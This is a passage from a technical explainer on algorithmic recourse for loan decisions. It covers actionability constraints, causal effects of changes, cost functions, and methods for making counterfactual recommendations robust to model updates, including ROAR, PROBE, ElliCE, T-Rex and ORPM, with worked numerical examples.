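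Gemou and colleagues measured both support and closeness to the boundary. For support, they used the distance to the 20th-nearest example of the desired class, and for closeness to the boundary, they used the estimate based on the steepness of the score. Closeness to the boundary predicted fairly well whether a search would succeed and how far it had to go, and adding support improved the prediction on every dataset. They measured distances in the internal representations of image and text models with linear final layers, so the result may not hold for a lender's table of incomes and debts. But a bank can easily compute the distance from the recommended data to the 20th-nearest borrower who repaid, and compare it with the same distance for typical borrowers. If the distance is unusually large, the bank has reason to doubt the recommendation, regardless of its score.

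### When going further undoes the approval

Most people would read "raise your income to $45,000" as "to at least $45,000". Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, call this assumption monotonicity. A recommendation is monotone in a feature if the model still accepts the person after any further change in the recommended direction, such as an even higher income or an even lower debt. In a linear model, going further in that direction always helps, because each weight has the same sign everywhere.

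Complex models offer no such guarantee. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest of 20 decision trees on California census survey data to predict whether a person has a high income. In their example, a counterfactual fails if the person increases their working hours further. They chose this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Still, a person who receives the advice can't tell whether theirs is such a case.

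This can happen even with the small decision tree from the loan example. The applicant could wait three more years and qualify under the tree's rule for incomes below $42,000. If they then got a raise to $42,000, the tree would apply its $5,000 limit on card debt instead and refuse them.

In another of Günther and colleagues' examples, which uses a single decision tree, the advice to someone with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. This still holds if they work more than 32 hours, but the accompanying statement of validity covers education only up to a master's degree. A doctorate falls under a different set of conditions, so the advice no longer guarantees the result, although the tree might still accept someone with one.

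Asking for a little more of the recommended change to make the advice safer could move the person out of the accepted region. To check for this, the bank can start from the recommended values and move each feature in the advice further in the same direction, as far as is realistic. It runs every step through the model and notes the first rejection. It then does the same for features that the advice doesn't mention but that are likely to rise anyway, such as income and age. If the model rejects any of these versions, the bank has to state the limit along with the advice or recommend a different change.

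## Testing whether the person can make the change

Suppose again that a public pay scale fixes the loan applicant's salary at $30,000, and that the bank recommends an income of $50,000. This target has a margin of 0.4, and both the retrained model and the equally accurate second model would approve an applicant who met it. But this applicant can't meet it, and a wider margin would require an even higher income.

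The bank can show that this recommendation is unattainable by finding one obstacle to it, but to show that no attainable change exists, it has to rule out every change the applicant might make, alone or in combination. If an attainable change exists, the bank should recommend it; otherwise, further recommendations will waste the applicant's time.

### Features that cannot change, or change in only one direction

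People can't change their birth dates or get younger, and they can earn a doctorate but not lose one. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) built these limits into the search for advice. For a person with data x, they define an action set A(x) containing every change the designer permits. Each action a lists the change in every feature, so following it turns x into x + a. They call a feature immutable if its only permitted change is zero, and conditionally immutable if this is true only from some starting values, as with a doctorate the person already has.

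Drawing up an action set takes judgement as well as logic. People can marry, but Ustun and colleagues think a model's designer should not count marriage as something a person can change to get a better decision. In one of their demonstrations, they let every feature change except age and number of dependants. The options for a 28-year-old then included reducing the number of payments 30–59 days late from one to none. Nobody can undo a late payment, although a lender may stop counting it after a while. The designer should therefore be able to name something a person could do to change each feature in the action set.

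Restricting the search to changeable features can also mislead people. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such an explanation might hide that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed characteristic, and people might then believe they controlled the outcome. In the law-student experiment, an action set that kept race fixed would have hidden the network's dependence on race. A bank should use the action set to find advice, but search without it to check whether the decision is open to challenge.

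### Limits on amount and time

A person may be able to change a feature in the right direction, but not far enough or soon enough. Without limits on these changes, almost any model appears to offer recourse. Ustun and colleagues show that if features can change by any amount, a linear model offers recourse to everyone as long as at least one feature with a non-zero weight can change, because a large enough change in that feature makes up for any shortfall. For example, an applicant might qualify by raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million. Once every feature has limits, a model that uses even one immutable feature may leave some people with no recourse.

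Say our applicant needs the loan within a year and can put at most $3,000 towards their card debt by then.

| Feature | Largest helpful change within a year | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 0 |
| Card debt | $3,000 less | 0.75 |
| Time in the job | One more year | 0.30 |
| All together | | 1.05 |

The applicant needs 1.2 points. In a linear model the gains add up, so changes within these limits can yield at most 1.05 points, which is not enough. The bank will therefore find no options within these limits, whatever search method it uses. Loosening the limits may produce a long and varied list, but the applicant won't be able to follow any option on it.

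If the applicant can pay off $4,000 of debt instead, that adds 1.0 to the score, and waiting a year adds 0.3. Together they are enough for approval. Neither change works alone, since paying without waiting leaves a score of −0.2 and waiting without paying leaves −0.9. A bank that tests only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that this applicant has no recourse.

If a bank overestimates what an applicant can change, it may recommend something they can't do, and if it underestimates this, it may wrongly conclude that no change would work. The bank should therefore assume strict limits on what the applicant can change when it recommends a change, and generous limits when it claims that no change would work.

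Ustun and colleagues set loose limits on feature changes in their audits and use the cost of each change to identify drastic ones. They define cost as the largest percentile shift in any one feature. If a person's lowest cost is 0.25, every route to approval requires moving at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. A single audit can therefore be used to find who would have recourse under many different limits. For example, if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles, everyone whose lowest cost exceeds 0.5 would have no recourse.

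### Searching every permitted change

Adding up the largest gains works for a linear model whose features can change independently. An action set may also contain rules such as "change at most one of these features", and then the bank needs a proper search. Ustun and colleagues use an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It works as follows:

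1. For each changeable feature j, list the permitted changes aⱼₖ, including no change.
2. Calculate the cost cⱼₖ of each change in advance.
3. Give each change a variable vⱼₖ, which is 1 if the recommendation includes the change and 0 if it doesn't. Require exactly one of these variables to be 1 for each feature.
4. Require the total gain in score, the sum of wⱼaⱼₖvⱼₖ, to be at least as large as the person's shortfall.
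5. Minimise the total cost, the sum of cⱼₖvⱼₖ.

The solver returns either the smallest permitted change or a proof that none exists. In the experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. Many other search methods can't prove that no permitted change exists. If a gradient-based search finds nothing, it may have got stuck, or there may be no permitted change.

Our applicant can pay $0 to $4,000 toward debt, in steps of $1,000, and wait zero or one year, which gives ten combinations. Only paying $4,000 and waiting the full year reaches 1.2 points. If the applicant can pay at most $3,000, none of the eight remaining combinations works.

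The step size can affect the answer. The applicant actually needs to pay off only $3,600 if they also wait a year. If they could afford $3,700, a search in steps of $1,000 would stop at $3,000 and wrongly find that they had no recourse. Ustun and colleagues show that a fine enough grid avoids this problem. They also give a version without a grid, but it handles only linear cost functions.

Their audits show how much routine choices in building a model can affect recourse. Using records of 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained nine models that differed only in the strength of a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. They assumed that customers could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. The penalty had little effect on the models' error rates. Everyone had recourse when the penalty was small, but as it grew, the models dropped features that customers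 could change, and more people had no recourse. The median cost for those who still had recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

Repeating the audit with different action sets showed that the lack of recourse came from a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Someone who has defaulted can never change that record. If the lender instead records whether the person defaulted recently, the same person can qualify again after some time. Changing the model is the better remedy here, because no advice could help the people it excludes.

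The training data also affect how hard it is for a rejected applicant to get approved. On a dataset of 150,000 borrowers, Ustun and colleagues compared a model trained on all ages with one trained without people under 35, and set both to approve 10% of cases. Among young adults, the median difficulty of getting approved, which they call the cost of recourse, was 0.14 with the first model and 0.66 with the second. A lender that buys a model trained on other companies' customers should therefore audit it on its own customers.

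### Checking models that are not linear

For a nonlinear model, one could apply the integer program to a linear approximation near the person's data. Ustun and colleagues note that this may find a change that works but can't prove that none exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) describes a method for any type of model. It constructs a reachable set, which contains every version of their data the person could reach under the constraints, and runs the model on each version.

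If the model accepts any of the feature combinations the person could reach, the person has recourse. If it accepts none and the set of combinations is complete, the person has no recourse. If it accepts none but the set is incomplete, the method gives no verdict and flags the person as someone who may have no recourse. To save time, one can start with a partial set for everyone and build the complete set only for the people flagged. A complete set can still become very large, since ten features with ten permitted values each give ten billion combinations.

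A reachable set depends on the person, not the model, so the bank can reuse it for any number of models. The applicant who can pay off $4,000 has ten reachable points. The current model accepts one of them, the model retrained with a lower income weight accepts none, and the second model, equally accurate on past loans, accepts three. One of those three is paying off $3,000 and waiting a year, so even the applicant who can afford only $3,000 would have recourse if the bank had chosen the second model.

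*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of check into a score for each feature, equal to the share of permitted changes to that feature that would lead to approval. If the applicant could pay off all $6,000 of their card debt in steps of $1,000, two of the six possible payments would be enough, so the score for card debt would be one third. Because the applicant can pay off at most $4,000, the score is zero. The scores are meant to avoid explanations that list important features whose change would not help the person. Card debt has a large weight in the bank's formula, but no permitted change to it would be enough by itself to get this applicant approved.

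However, a score of zero for every feature doesn't prove that someone has no recourse. The applicant with the $4,000 limit scores zero for debt and for time in the job, but can qualify by changing both. The bank needs to test combinations of changes before it tells anyone that nothing will work.

### Changes that bring other changes with them

"Increase your income" describes a result, not how to reach it. Barocas and colleagues point out that a person could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. Each of these can also affect other features. For example, moving to a new employer resets the time in the job to zero. Another applicant has the same data as ours, but their salary can rise. The target of $45,000 applies only if their current employer gives them the raise now. If the raise comes after a year, they need $41,250, and if they move to a new employer now, they need $48,750.

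Time can also make a recommendation pointless. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a person could get credit with either $5,000 more income or six more months in their job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, they might as well wait. But if they need credit immediately and can move to a better-paid job at once, income is more useful to mention.

A person may also undo the benefit of good advice by changing something it didn't mention. Someone told to raise their income and reduce their debt may change jobs without knowing that the lender counts length of employment. Ustun and colleagues suggest that the recommendation also list the features that must not change.

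Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, state the objection in causal terms. A counterfactual specifies new values for some features and leaves the others as they are, but in reality a change in one feature often causes changes in others. Their smallest example has two features:

salary → bank balance

The lender approves an applicant if their salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If only one feature changes, they need either a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

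Now suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary, so that their balance equals 0.3 × salary plus an amount that depends on the individual. The effect of a raise then takes three steps to calculate:

1. Find the individual amount from the present data. Here it is $25,000 − 0.3 × $75,000 = $2,500.
2. Set the salary to its new value, for example $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. The balance becomes 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

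The new total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so the lender approves. The applicant needs a raise of $10,000, not $25,000, because each extra dollar of salary adds $1 to the total directly and another $1.50 through savings.

Ignoring such effects can also produce advice that fails. In another of their examples, a farming team moves its rice paddy to higher ground to increase the yield, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height, which may cancel the benefit. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera prove that changing exactly the features named in a counterfactual will in general produce the data it describes only if no other feature depends on them. They therefore search for the set of actions that takes the least effort, calculating the consequences of each set and checking whether the model's output would be favourable.

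A test on the German credit data compared the causal method with advice taken directly from counterfactuals, for 50 people whom the model had classified as risky. The counterfactual advice required 39% more effort on average for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period.

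These savings depend on the causal model being right. The researchers estimated its equations by linear regression and assumed that no hidden factor influenced several features at once. They calculated the results from the same equations, and nobody followed the advice in practice. If the applicant in their salary example saves only 10% of any raise, each extra dollar of salary adds $1.50 in total instead of $2.50, and the $10,000 raise leaves them $10,000 short. A bank that isn't sure of the savings rate can calculate the result for a range of rates and recommend a salary that works for the lowest plausible one.

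The causal view also corrects a common mistake in drawing up action sets, which is to treat features that people can't change directly as fixed. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera distinguish between immutable features, such as race, features that people can change directly, such as a bank balance, and features that change only as a result of other actions, such as a credit score. If the designer freezes the credit score, the search will miss every route to approval that depends on improving it.

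Their formulation still assumes that each action changes one feature directly. A new job changes both income and time in the job, and they left such actions to later work. A designer can deal with this by listing real actions, such as "move to a new employer", and specifying how each one changes every feature it affects.

### Circumstances that are not in the data

*The Perils of Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) gives the example of a person who learns that they would have got a loan if they had worked full-time instead of part-time. Working more hours is at least possible for most part-time workers, but not for a parent who can't find or afford childcare, although their loan file may be identical to that of a colleague who could work more. The suggestion would pass all the checks so far for both of them, because the feature can change, it can change in the right direction, and many people with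 similar data have changed it.

The lender could try to learn more about each person to give better advice. Barocas and colleagues mention illness, a new baby, an aging relative who needs care, and plans to return to school as things that affect whether someone can look for a new job. But collecting this information would invade people's privacy, and the lender might use it against them. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on people's lives to respect their choices.

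It is less intrusive to ask people which features they can't change, without asking why. A parent can rule out longer working hours without mentioning a child. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) study this approach in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*. They distinguish hard constraints, which rule out changing a feature for a particular person, from soft constraints, which express how difficult the person finds each of the remaining changes. People can state both before the search begins by marking what they can't change and then ranking or scoring the rest.

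Budde and colleagues tested how much recourse people still have when they can change fewer features. They simulated loan applicants based on the German credit data, with four features that the designer considered changeable: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. They then let each person change only a random selection of these. One method searched a grid of possible actions using the true causal equations and accepted only plausible results, meaning records at least as likely in the population as the person's current one. The other method used a neural network trained to produce recommendations quickly, and it encouraged plausible results without requiring them.

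| Features each person could change | Grid search: valid recommendations | Neural network: valid recommendations | Neural network: plausible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two changeable features, the grid search found a valid and plausible recommendation for only about half of the applicants. The neural network's recommendations were still valid 99% of the time, but more than half of them led to records less likely than the applicants' original records. On real records from the dataset of 150,000 borrowers, the network's validity fell from 88% to 75% when people could change only a random selection of features.

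The average cost of the grid search's recommendations rose only slightly, from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one. This average leaves out the people for whom the search found no valid recommendation. An audit should also report the share of people with no attainable change, because the average cost alone would miss the main effect of the constraints.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. In a further simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to income or anything else in the file. They then let race influence which two features a person was likely to be able to change. Differences in cost and plausibility appeared between the racial groups, although an audit that used the same action set for everyone would have found none. Because the researchers built the inequality into the simulation, the result doesn't measure how common it is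 among real borrowers, but it does show that a lender can't establish that recourse is equally available if it assumes everyone can change the same things.

People can also judge a finished recommendation. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024) object that researchers usually decide by intuition whether an explanation is actionable. They define an explanation as actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. They developed seven statements for people to rate, including that the information is relevant to their circumstances, that it lets them identify at least one feasible action, and that they can break that action into steps.

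In the study, 83 people rated explanations with the tool and another 82 compared pairs of explanations. The two groups' judgements agreed, and participants found explanations that recommended specific actions the most actionable. They were judging hypothetical cases, so the ratings measure how actionable the advice seemed, not whether anyone could carry it out. A lender that uses the tool should ask the applicant the questions, because another person won't know, for example, that the applicant has no childcare.

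### How well cost functions measure difficulty

When several changes are attainable, a search needs a cost function to choose among them. Most cost functions use population statistics. For generating advice, Ustun and colleagues propose a percentile-based measure that assigns a move from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income about six and a half times the cost of a move from the 50th to the 55th.

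Barocas and colleagues argue that no such calculation can measure difficulty. A year in the job may be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, although the work required of the applicant is the same. They think the measure should reflect the money, effort or time a change would take, and that this varies from person to person. A change may also help or harm the applicant in ways unrelated to the loan. Someone who needs a new employer's health insurance won't stay in their present job just to improve their credit application, while a higher income is worth having even without the loan.

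In their survey, Karimi and colleagues describe a case in which effort and distance even move in opposite directions. A person who takes the correct dose of a medicine recovers from their headache, while one who takes more than the recommended dose may not, and so has done more but changed their symptoms less.

Another approach is to ask people which of two features is harder to change. *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (2020) uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning paired comparisons into a scale. If features i and j have costs βᵢ and βⱼ, the probability that someone considers i harder to change is

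pᵢⱼ = exp(βᵢ) / (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Experts can say which of two features is harder to change more easily than they can give each feature an exact difficulty score, so the method works from their comparisons. If 80% of those asked say that income is harder to change than card debt, income's score must exceed debt's by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. The method then finds the scores that best fit all the answers.

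The comparisons determine only the differences between costs, which can be a problem when an option involves several changes. Suppose debt and time in the job each have a cost of 0.5, and income has a cost of 1.89. Changing debt and time in the job together has a cost of 1.0, which is lower than the cost of changing income. Adding 1 to all three costs fits the answers equally well, but the combination then has a cost of 3.0, which is higher than the 2.89 for income. The search's recommendation therefore depends on an additional assumption about the overall level of the costs. The comparisons also don't distinguish between a $1,000 raise and a $20,000 one.

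Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, compared popular cost functions on four metrics that test whether a function meets the minimal requirements of a meaningful distance. Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only when large language models acted as additional judges in place of people, and Kenny and colleagues recommend this version in practice. It is a reasonable default for a lender that knows nothing about a person's preferences, but a consistent measure of distance can still be wrong about how hard a change is for a particular applicant. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (2024) points out that two people with identical data can have very different costs.

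Some methods try to allow for not knowing how hard each change would be for a particular person. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) builds a set of options to cover this uncertainty, and *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) asks people to choose between options in a dialogue.

Even a cost function based on the person's own preferences can't replace a list of changes they are unable to make. Budde and colleagues simulated people who ranked the four loan features by difficulty without ruling any out. When the grid search ignored the rankings, 61% of people received a recommendation that involved their lowest-ranked feature. When each step down the ranking raised the cost by the same amount, the figure fell to 44%. With the neural network, it fell from 85% to 3%, but the share of results that were plausible also fell,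 from 89% to 53%. A high cost makes the search less likely to change a feature, but the search can still change it when the alternatives are worse. If someone ranked income last because they can't change it at all, a recommendation that involves changing it is useless to them.

*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) proposes a similar separation in its model of how people choose. After a two-day study in which 41 participants considered realistic credit applications, the researchers suggested that people judge whether a change is acceptable as well as how large it is, and give some features more weight than others. A lender can likewise rule out impossible changes before comparing the difficulty of the rest. For our applicant, this removes income from the search, and the bank can then compare the difficulty of the remaining combinations of debt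 repayment and waiting.

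## Moving a single recommendation away from the boundary

The applicant whose data match ours but whose salary can rise can get a $15,000 raise, but the bank may still refuse them afterwards. The bank could reduce this risk by offering several options, or it could keep the single recommendation and ask for a raise larger than the minimum. How much larger depends on what the recommendation has to withstand.

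### Guarding against changes in the weights

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* introduced a method called ROAR for protecting recommendations against model updates. The 2017 search minimises the current model's prediction loss plus a distance. ROAR instead uses the largest loss that any permitted change in the weights could cause:

max over permitted δ of loss(w + δ, x′) + λ × cost(x, x′)

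Here w is the list of weights and δ is a list of changes to them. The designer limits either how much each weight may change or the overall length of δ. The search finds the change in weights that does the most damage to the current recommendation, then adjusts the recommendation to do better under that change. It repeats both steps until the objective stops improving.

For the bank's linear model, the worst change is easy to find. Suppose each weight may move by up to 0.05 and the constant stays fixed. Since income, debt and years are never negative, the least favourable model lowers every weight by 0.05:

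score = 0.75 × income − 0.55 × debt + 0.25 × years − 2.4

If debt and time in the job stay the same, this model approves the application at an income of about $50,700 or more, so the recommended raise grows from $15,000 to about $20,700. The following table compares the three single changes.

| Largest movement of any weight | Raise alone | Debt repayment alone | Waiting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
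| 0 | $15,000 | $4,800 | 4 years |
| 0.05 | $20,700 | $5,640 | 6.2 years |
| 0.1 | $27,100 | Not enough, even with no debt left | 9.5 years |

With the margin, every option requires a larger change, and a large enough margin rules one out. If the weights may move by more than 0.075, the least favourable model rejects this applicant even with the card fully paid off.

The result also depends on how the bank records its data, because that affects which models are allowed when each weight may move by 0.05. Suppose the bank records each feature as a difference from the average applicant, who earns $40,000, owes $6,000 and has been in the job for three years. Changing the constant from −2.4 to 0.2 keeps the model's decisions the same. If each weight may move by 0.05 and the new constant stays fixed, the applicant needs a raise of only $16,700, because the changes in the weights now multiply smaller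 numbers.

The ROAR experiments expressed continuous features as standard deviations from their averages and let each model weight change by up to 0.1. They used the German credit data before and after correction, 2,102 small-business loans from California, and records of 649 students at two Portuguese schools. The table gives the average cost, which is the sum of absolute changes to the features, and the share of recommendations that still got a favorable prediction from a model trained on the corrected credit data, later loans, or the other school's records.

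| Data and model | 2017 method: cost | Still accepted | ROAR: cost | Still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Students, logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
| German credit, neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Business loans, neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
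| Students, neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

More of ROAR's recommendations survived in every row. In the second row they also had a lower average cost, so the 2017 search had missed the closest counterfactuals. For that row, an integer program found recommendations with an average cost of 1.50, but only 16% of them survived.

For neural networks, ROAR uses a linear approximation of the model near the applicant. On the German credit data, the current network accepted only 78% of ROAR's recommendations, so 22% failed before any update. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) identifies the linear approximation as a source of error and cites recent comparisons in which ROAR's recommendations did not last well.

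ROAR optimizes for the worst case, but its search isn't guaranteed to find a recommendation that stays valid under every permitted model change. Jiang and colleagues list 18 methods for handling model changes, and ten of them, including ROAR, have no guarantee. Some later methods encode a neural network exactly in an integer program and guarantee validity throughout the permitted range, but they need more computing time. The ROAR paper also proves an upper limit on the extra change its recommendations require of applicants. At 95% confidence, one term of that limit is larger than the greatest distance between any two possible applicants, so a lender can learn little from the limit about the actual change required.

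### Choosing a failure rate for inexact results

ROAR assumes that the applicant reaches the recommended values exactly. Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, instead assume that the model stays fixed and the applicant misses those values slightly. In their method, PROBE, the applicant chooses an acceptable failure rate r. The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the amount by which the estimated failure rate exceeds r, the gap between the score and its target, and the cost.

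For a linear model and normally distributed errors, the required score follows directly from the failure-rate formula for inexact results:

required score = σ‖w‖ × Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and σ and ‖w‖ are again the size of the errors and the length of the weight vector. Suppose σ is 0.25 units, which is $2,500 of income, $500 of debt or three months in the job. For a failure rate of 5%, the applicant needs a score of 0.25 × 0.99 × 1.645 = 0.41, which requires a raise of (1.2 + 0.41) / 0.8 = 2.01 units, or about $20,100.

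| Accepted failure rate | Required score | Raise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | $15,000 |
| 35% | 0.10 | $16,200 |
| 20% | 0.21 | $17,600 |
| 5% | 0.41 | $20,100 |
| 1% | 0.58 | $22,200 |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | $24,600 |

Lowering the failure rate takes more money as the rate falls. The first $1,200 above the minimum lowers it by 15 percentage points, while lowering it by 4 points, from 5% to 1%, takes $2,100. Requiring a margin can also rule out some options. Paying off the whole card gives the applicant a margin of 0.3 and a failure rate of about 11%, so repaying debt alone cannot bring the rate down to 5%.

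The two kinds of protection are separate. The $20,100 raise falls just short of what the applicant needs if every weight moves against them by 0.05. To keep the failure rate at 5% under that least favourable model as well, they would need a raise of about $25,900.

For nonlinear models, PROBE applies the same formula to the slope of the score at the recommended point, so its estimate is reliable only where the score is nearly linear. Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive a version for tree-based models and one that simulates other kinds of error.

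The PROBE paper describes its recommendations as both lower in cost and more robust than those of worst-case methods. Its results for logistic regression support only the claim about cost when PROBE is compared with ROAR. On the dataset of 150,000 borrowers, PROBE's recommendations had an average cost of 0.60 and failed in 24% of simulated attempts, while ROAR's had an average cost of 1.74 and practically never failed. PROBE was set to allow a failure rate of up to 35%, so the difference in cost partly reflects a lower standard of safety. PROBE had a clearer advantage with neural networks. On the same data, it found an accepted recommendation for everyone, while ROAR found one for only 6% of people.

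### Which other models count as similar?

Limiting how far each weight can move may exclude relevant models and include irrelevant ones. The bank's equally accurate second model differs from the current one by 0.2 in two weights and by 1.2 in the constant, so it is far outside the range of 0.05. If the bank widened the limits to 0.2 for every weight and 1.2 for the constant, the range would include the second model, but also a model in which every weight and the constant are lower. The applicant would then need a raise of about $63,300, although the second model requires only $20,000.

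Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, define similar models by how well they fit the data. Their starting point is the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose loss on the training data is within ε of the lowest achievable loss. They approximate it by an ellipsoid around the current weights. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and wide where the data hardly constrain the weights. The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to the recommended data x′ is

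w·x′ − √(2ε × x′ᵀH⁻¹x′)

where H is the Hessian, the matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. ElliCE looks for the closest x′ for which this lowest score still reaches the threshold. It can also apply the formula to every record in the training data, keep those that pass, and recommend the nearest one.

The shape of the set affects how large a raise the applicant needs. Suppose the set is an ellipsoid that lets each of the loan model's three weights move by 0.05 if the others stay fixed, but doesn't let all three move that far at once. If the ellipsoid's axes line up with the features and the constant stays fixed, the applicant needs a raise of about $18,600, compared with $20,700 when all three weights can move by the full 0.05 together.

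The guarantee covers every model in the ellipsoid, but for most models the ellipsoid only approximates the Rashomon set, and with a neural network, ElliCE varies only the last layer. A bank that retrains the whole network could therefore end up with a model the guarantee doesn't cover.

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, restrict the new model's behaviour instead. The weights may change by any amount, provided that three conditions hold:

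- Averaged over the possible new models, the score at each point equals the current score.
- The scores of the possible new models vary little wherever there are real data.
- No model's score changes by more than γ (gamma) per unit of distance.

They then draw k random points xᵢ around the recommended data x′ and define the recommendation's stability as the average of

m(xᵢ) − γ‖x′ − xᵢ‖

where m(xᵢ) is the current network's score at xᵢ. Stability is high when the points nearby also have high scores and the score can't change quickly. Their theorem states that a new model's score at x′ will be at least this average minus a tolerance ε, with a probability that approaches 1 as k grows.

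The proof also assumes that, around x′, each new model's average score differs from the current model's by less than half of ε. A lender that knew this would already know much of what the guarantee is meant to establish.

The measure is also hard to satisfy when there are many features. One of their datasets, on home-equity credit, has 23. At the spread they recommend, a random point is about 0.47 units from x′ on average. If γ exceeds about 1.05, the stability therefore stays below the approval threshold of 0.5, even if the network gives every nearby point the highest possible score.

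In practice γ is often unknown, so Hamman and colleagues replace the second term with the observed difference in score, |m(x′) − m(xᵢ)|. Their algorithm, T-Rex, starts from any counterfactual and moves it in small steps until this simpler measure passes a chosen value. The theorem doesn't cover the simpler measure, but it worked well in their tests. On the home-equity data, 39% of the closest recommendations stayed valid after the model was retrained from new random starting weights. T-Rex raised this to 98%, but the average distance from the original input also rose, from 0.40 to 1.02. ROAR's recommendations had an average distance of 1.69, and 93% stayed valid.

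They also prove that for any recommendation, someone could construct a model that behaves almost exactly like the current one but would reject an applicant who followed it. Any guarantee that a recommendation will still work after the model changes therefore has to exclude some similar models, and a lender should ask whether its own updates could produce one of them.

Kostrzewa and colleagues let the user directly set the required level of agreement among models. They train a collection of models on different samples of the data and learn where real records lie at each level of average predicted probability. They then search for a nearby, realistic record whose average probability is above the chosen level. They describe this level as the minimum share of models that should agree, but an average probability can differ from that share. If six of ten models give an approval probability of 0.9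 and four give 0.4, the average is 0.7, although only 60% of the models approve. The method doesn't formally guarantee validity either.

### A game against the worst model on a list

A bank that has already trained several acceptable models can test a recommendation on exactly those. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, turns this into a game between a player who chooses a recommendation within a fixed cost budget and an opponent who chooses the model that judges it. The models can be of different types, such as a linear model and a decision tree. The algorithm, ORPM, works as follows:

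1. Give each of the n models an equal weight of 1/n.
2. Within the budget, find the recommendation with the lowest weighted average loss.
3. Calculate each model's loss for that recommendation.
4. Multiply each model's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η sets the size of the adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Models that are less favourable to the recommendation gain weight.
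5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. If the problem is convex, return the average of all the recommendations. For decision trees, return the candidate whose worst loss across the models is smallest.

In the example of the bank's two equally accurate models, the loss is the negative of the score and the budget is a straight-line distance of 1.241 units. Both models have a weight of one half in the first round. The best recommendation for that round scores 0.016 under the current model but −0.010 under the second, which means refusal. The second model's weight therefore increases, and the next recommendation includes more debt repayment and less income.

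Over many rounds, the average weights approach one quarter for the current model and three quarters for the second. The average recommendation approaches $8,300 more income, $1,670 less debt and four to five more months in the job, which brings the applicant to the threshold of both models. This is only about 2% further than the closest counterfactual for the current model alone. If the applicant changed only their income, satisfying both models would take a raise of $20,000 instead of $15,000.

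Jabbari measured how often all the models on a list accepted the same recommendation. Here "cost" means the straight-line distance, with each feature measured in standard deviations. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and ACSIncome contains US census data.

| Models that must all accept | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| German credit, 24 linear models | 57% at 2 | Almost 100% at 5 |
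| COMPAS, 24 linear models | 60% at 2 | 94% at 5 |
| ACSIncome, 24 linear models | 74% at 3 | 100% at 10 |
| COMPAS, 5 decision trees | 63% at 2 | 79% at 10 |

For the linear models on German credit, Jabbari also found that most failures occurred because individual models required more than the budget of 2 allowed. An average model could be satisfied within that budget for 92.5% of people, but every model could be satisfied for only 64.4%, even with a separate recommendation for each model. Requiring a single recommendation for all the models lowered this by about seven percentage points, to 57.2%. ORPM reached 57.1%, so a better search would hardly have helped.

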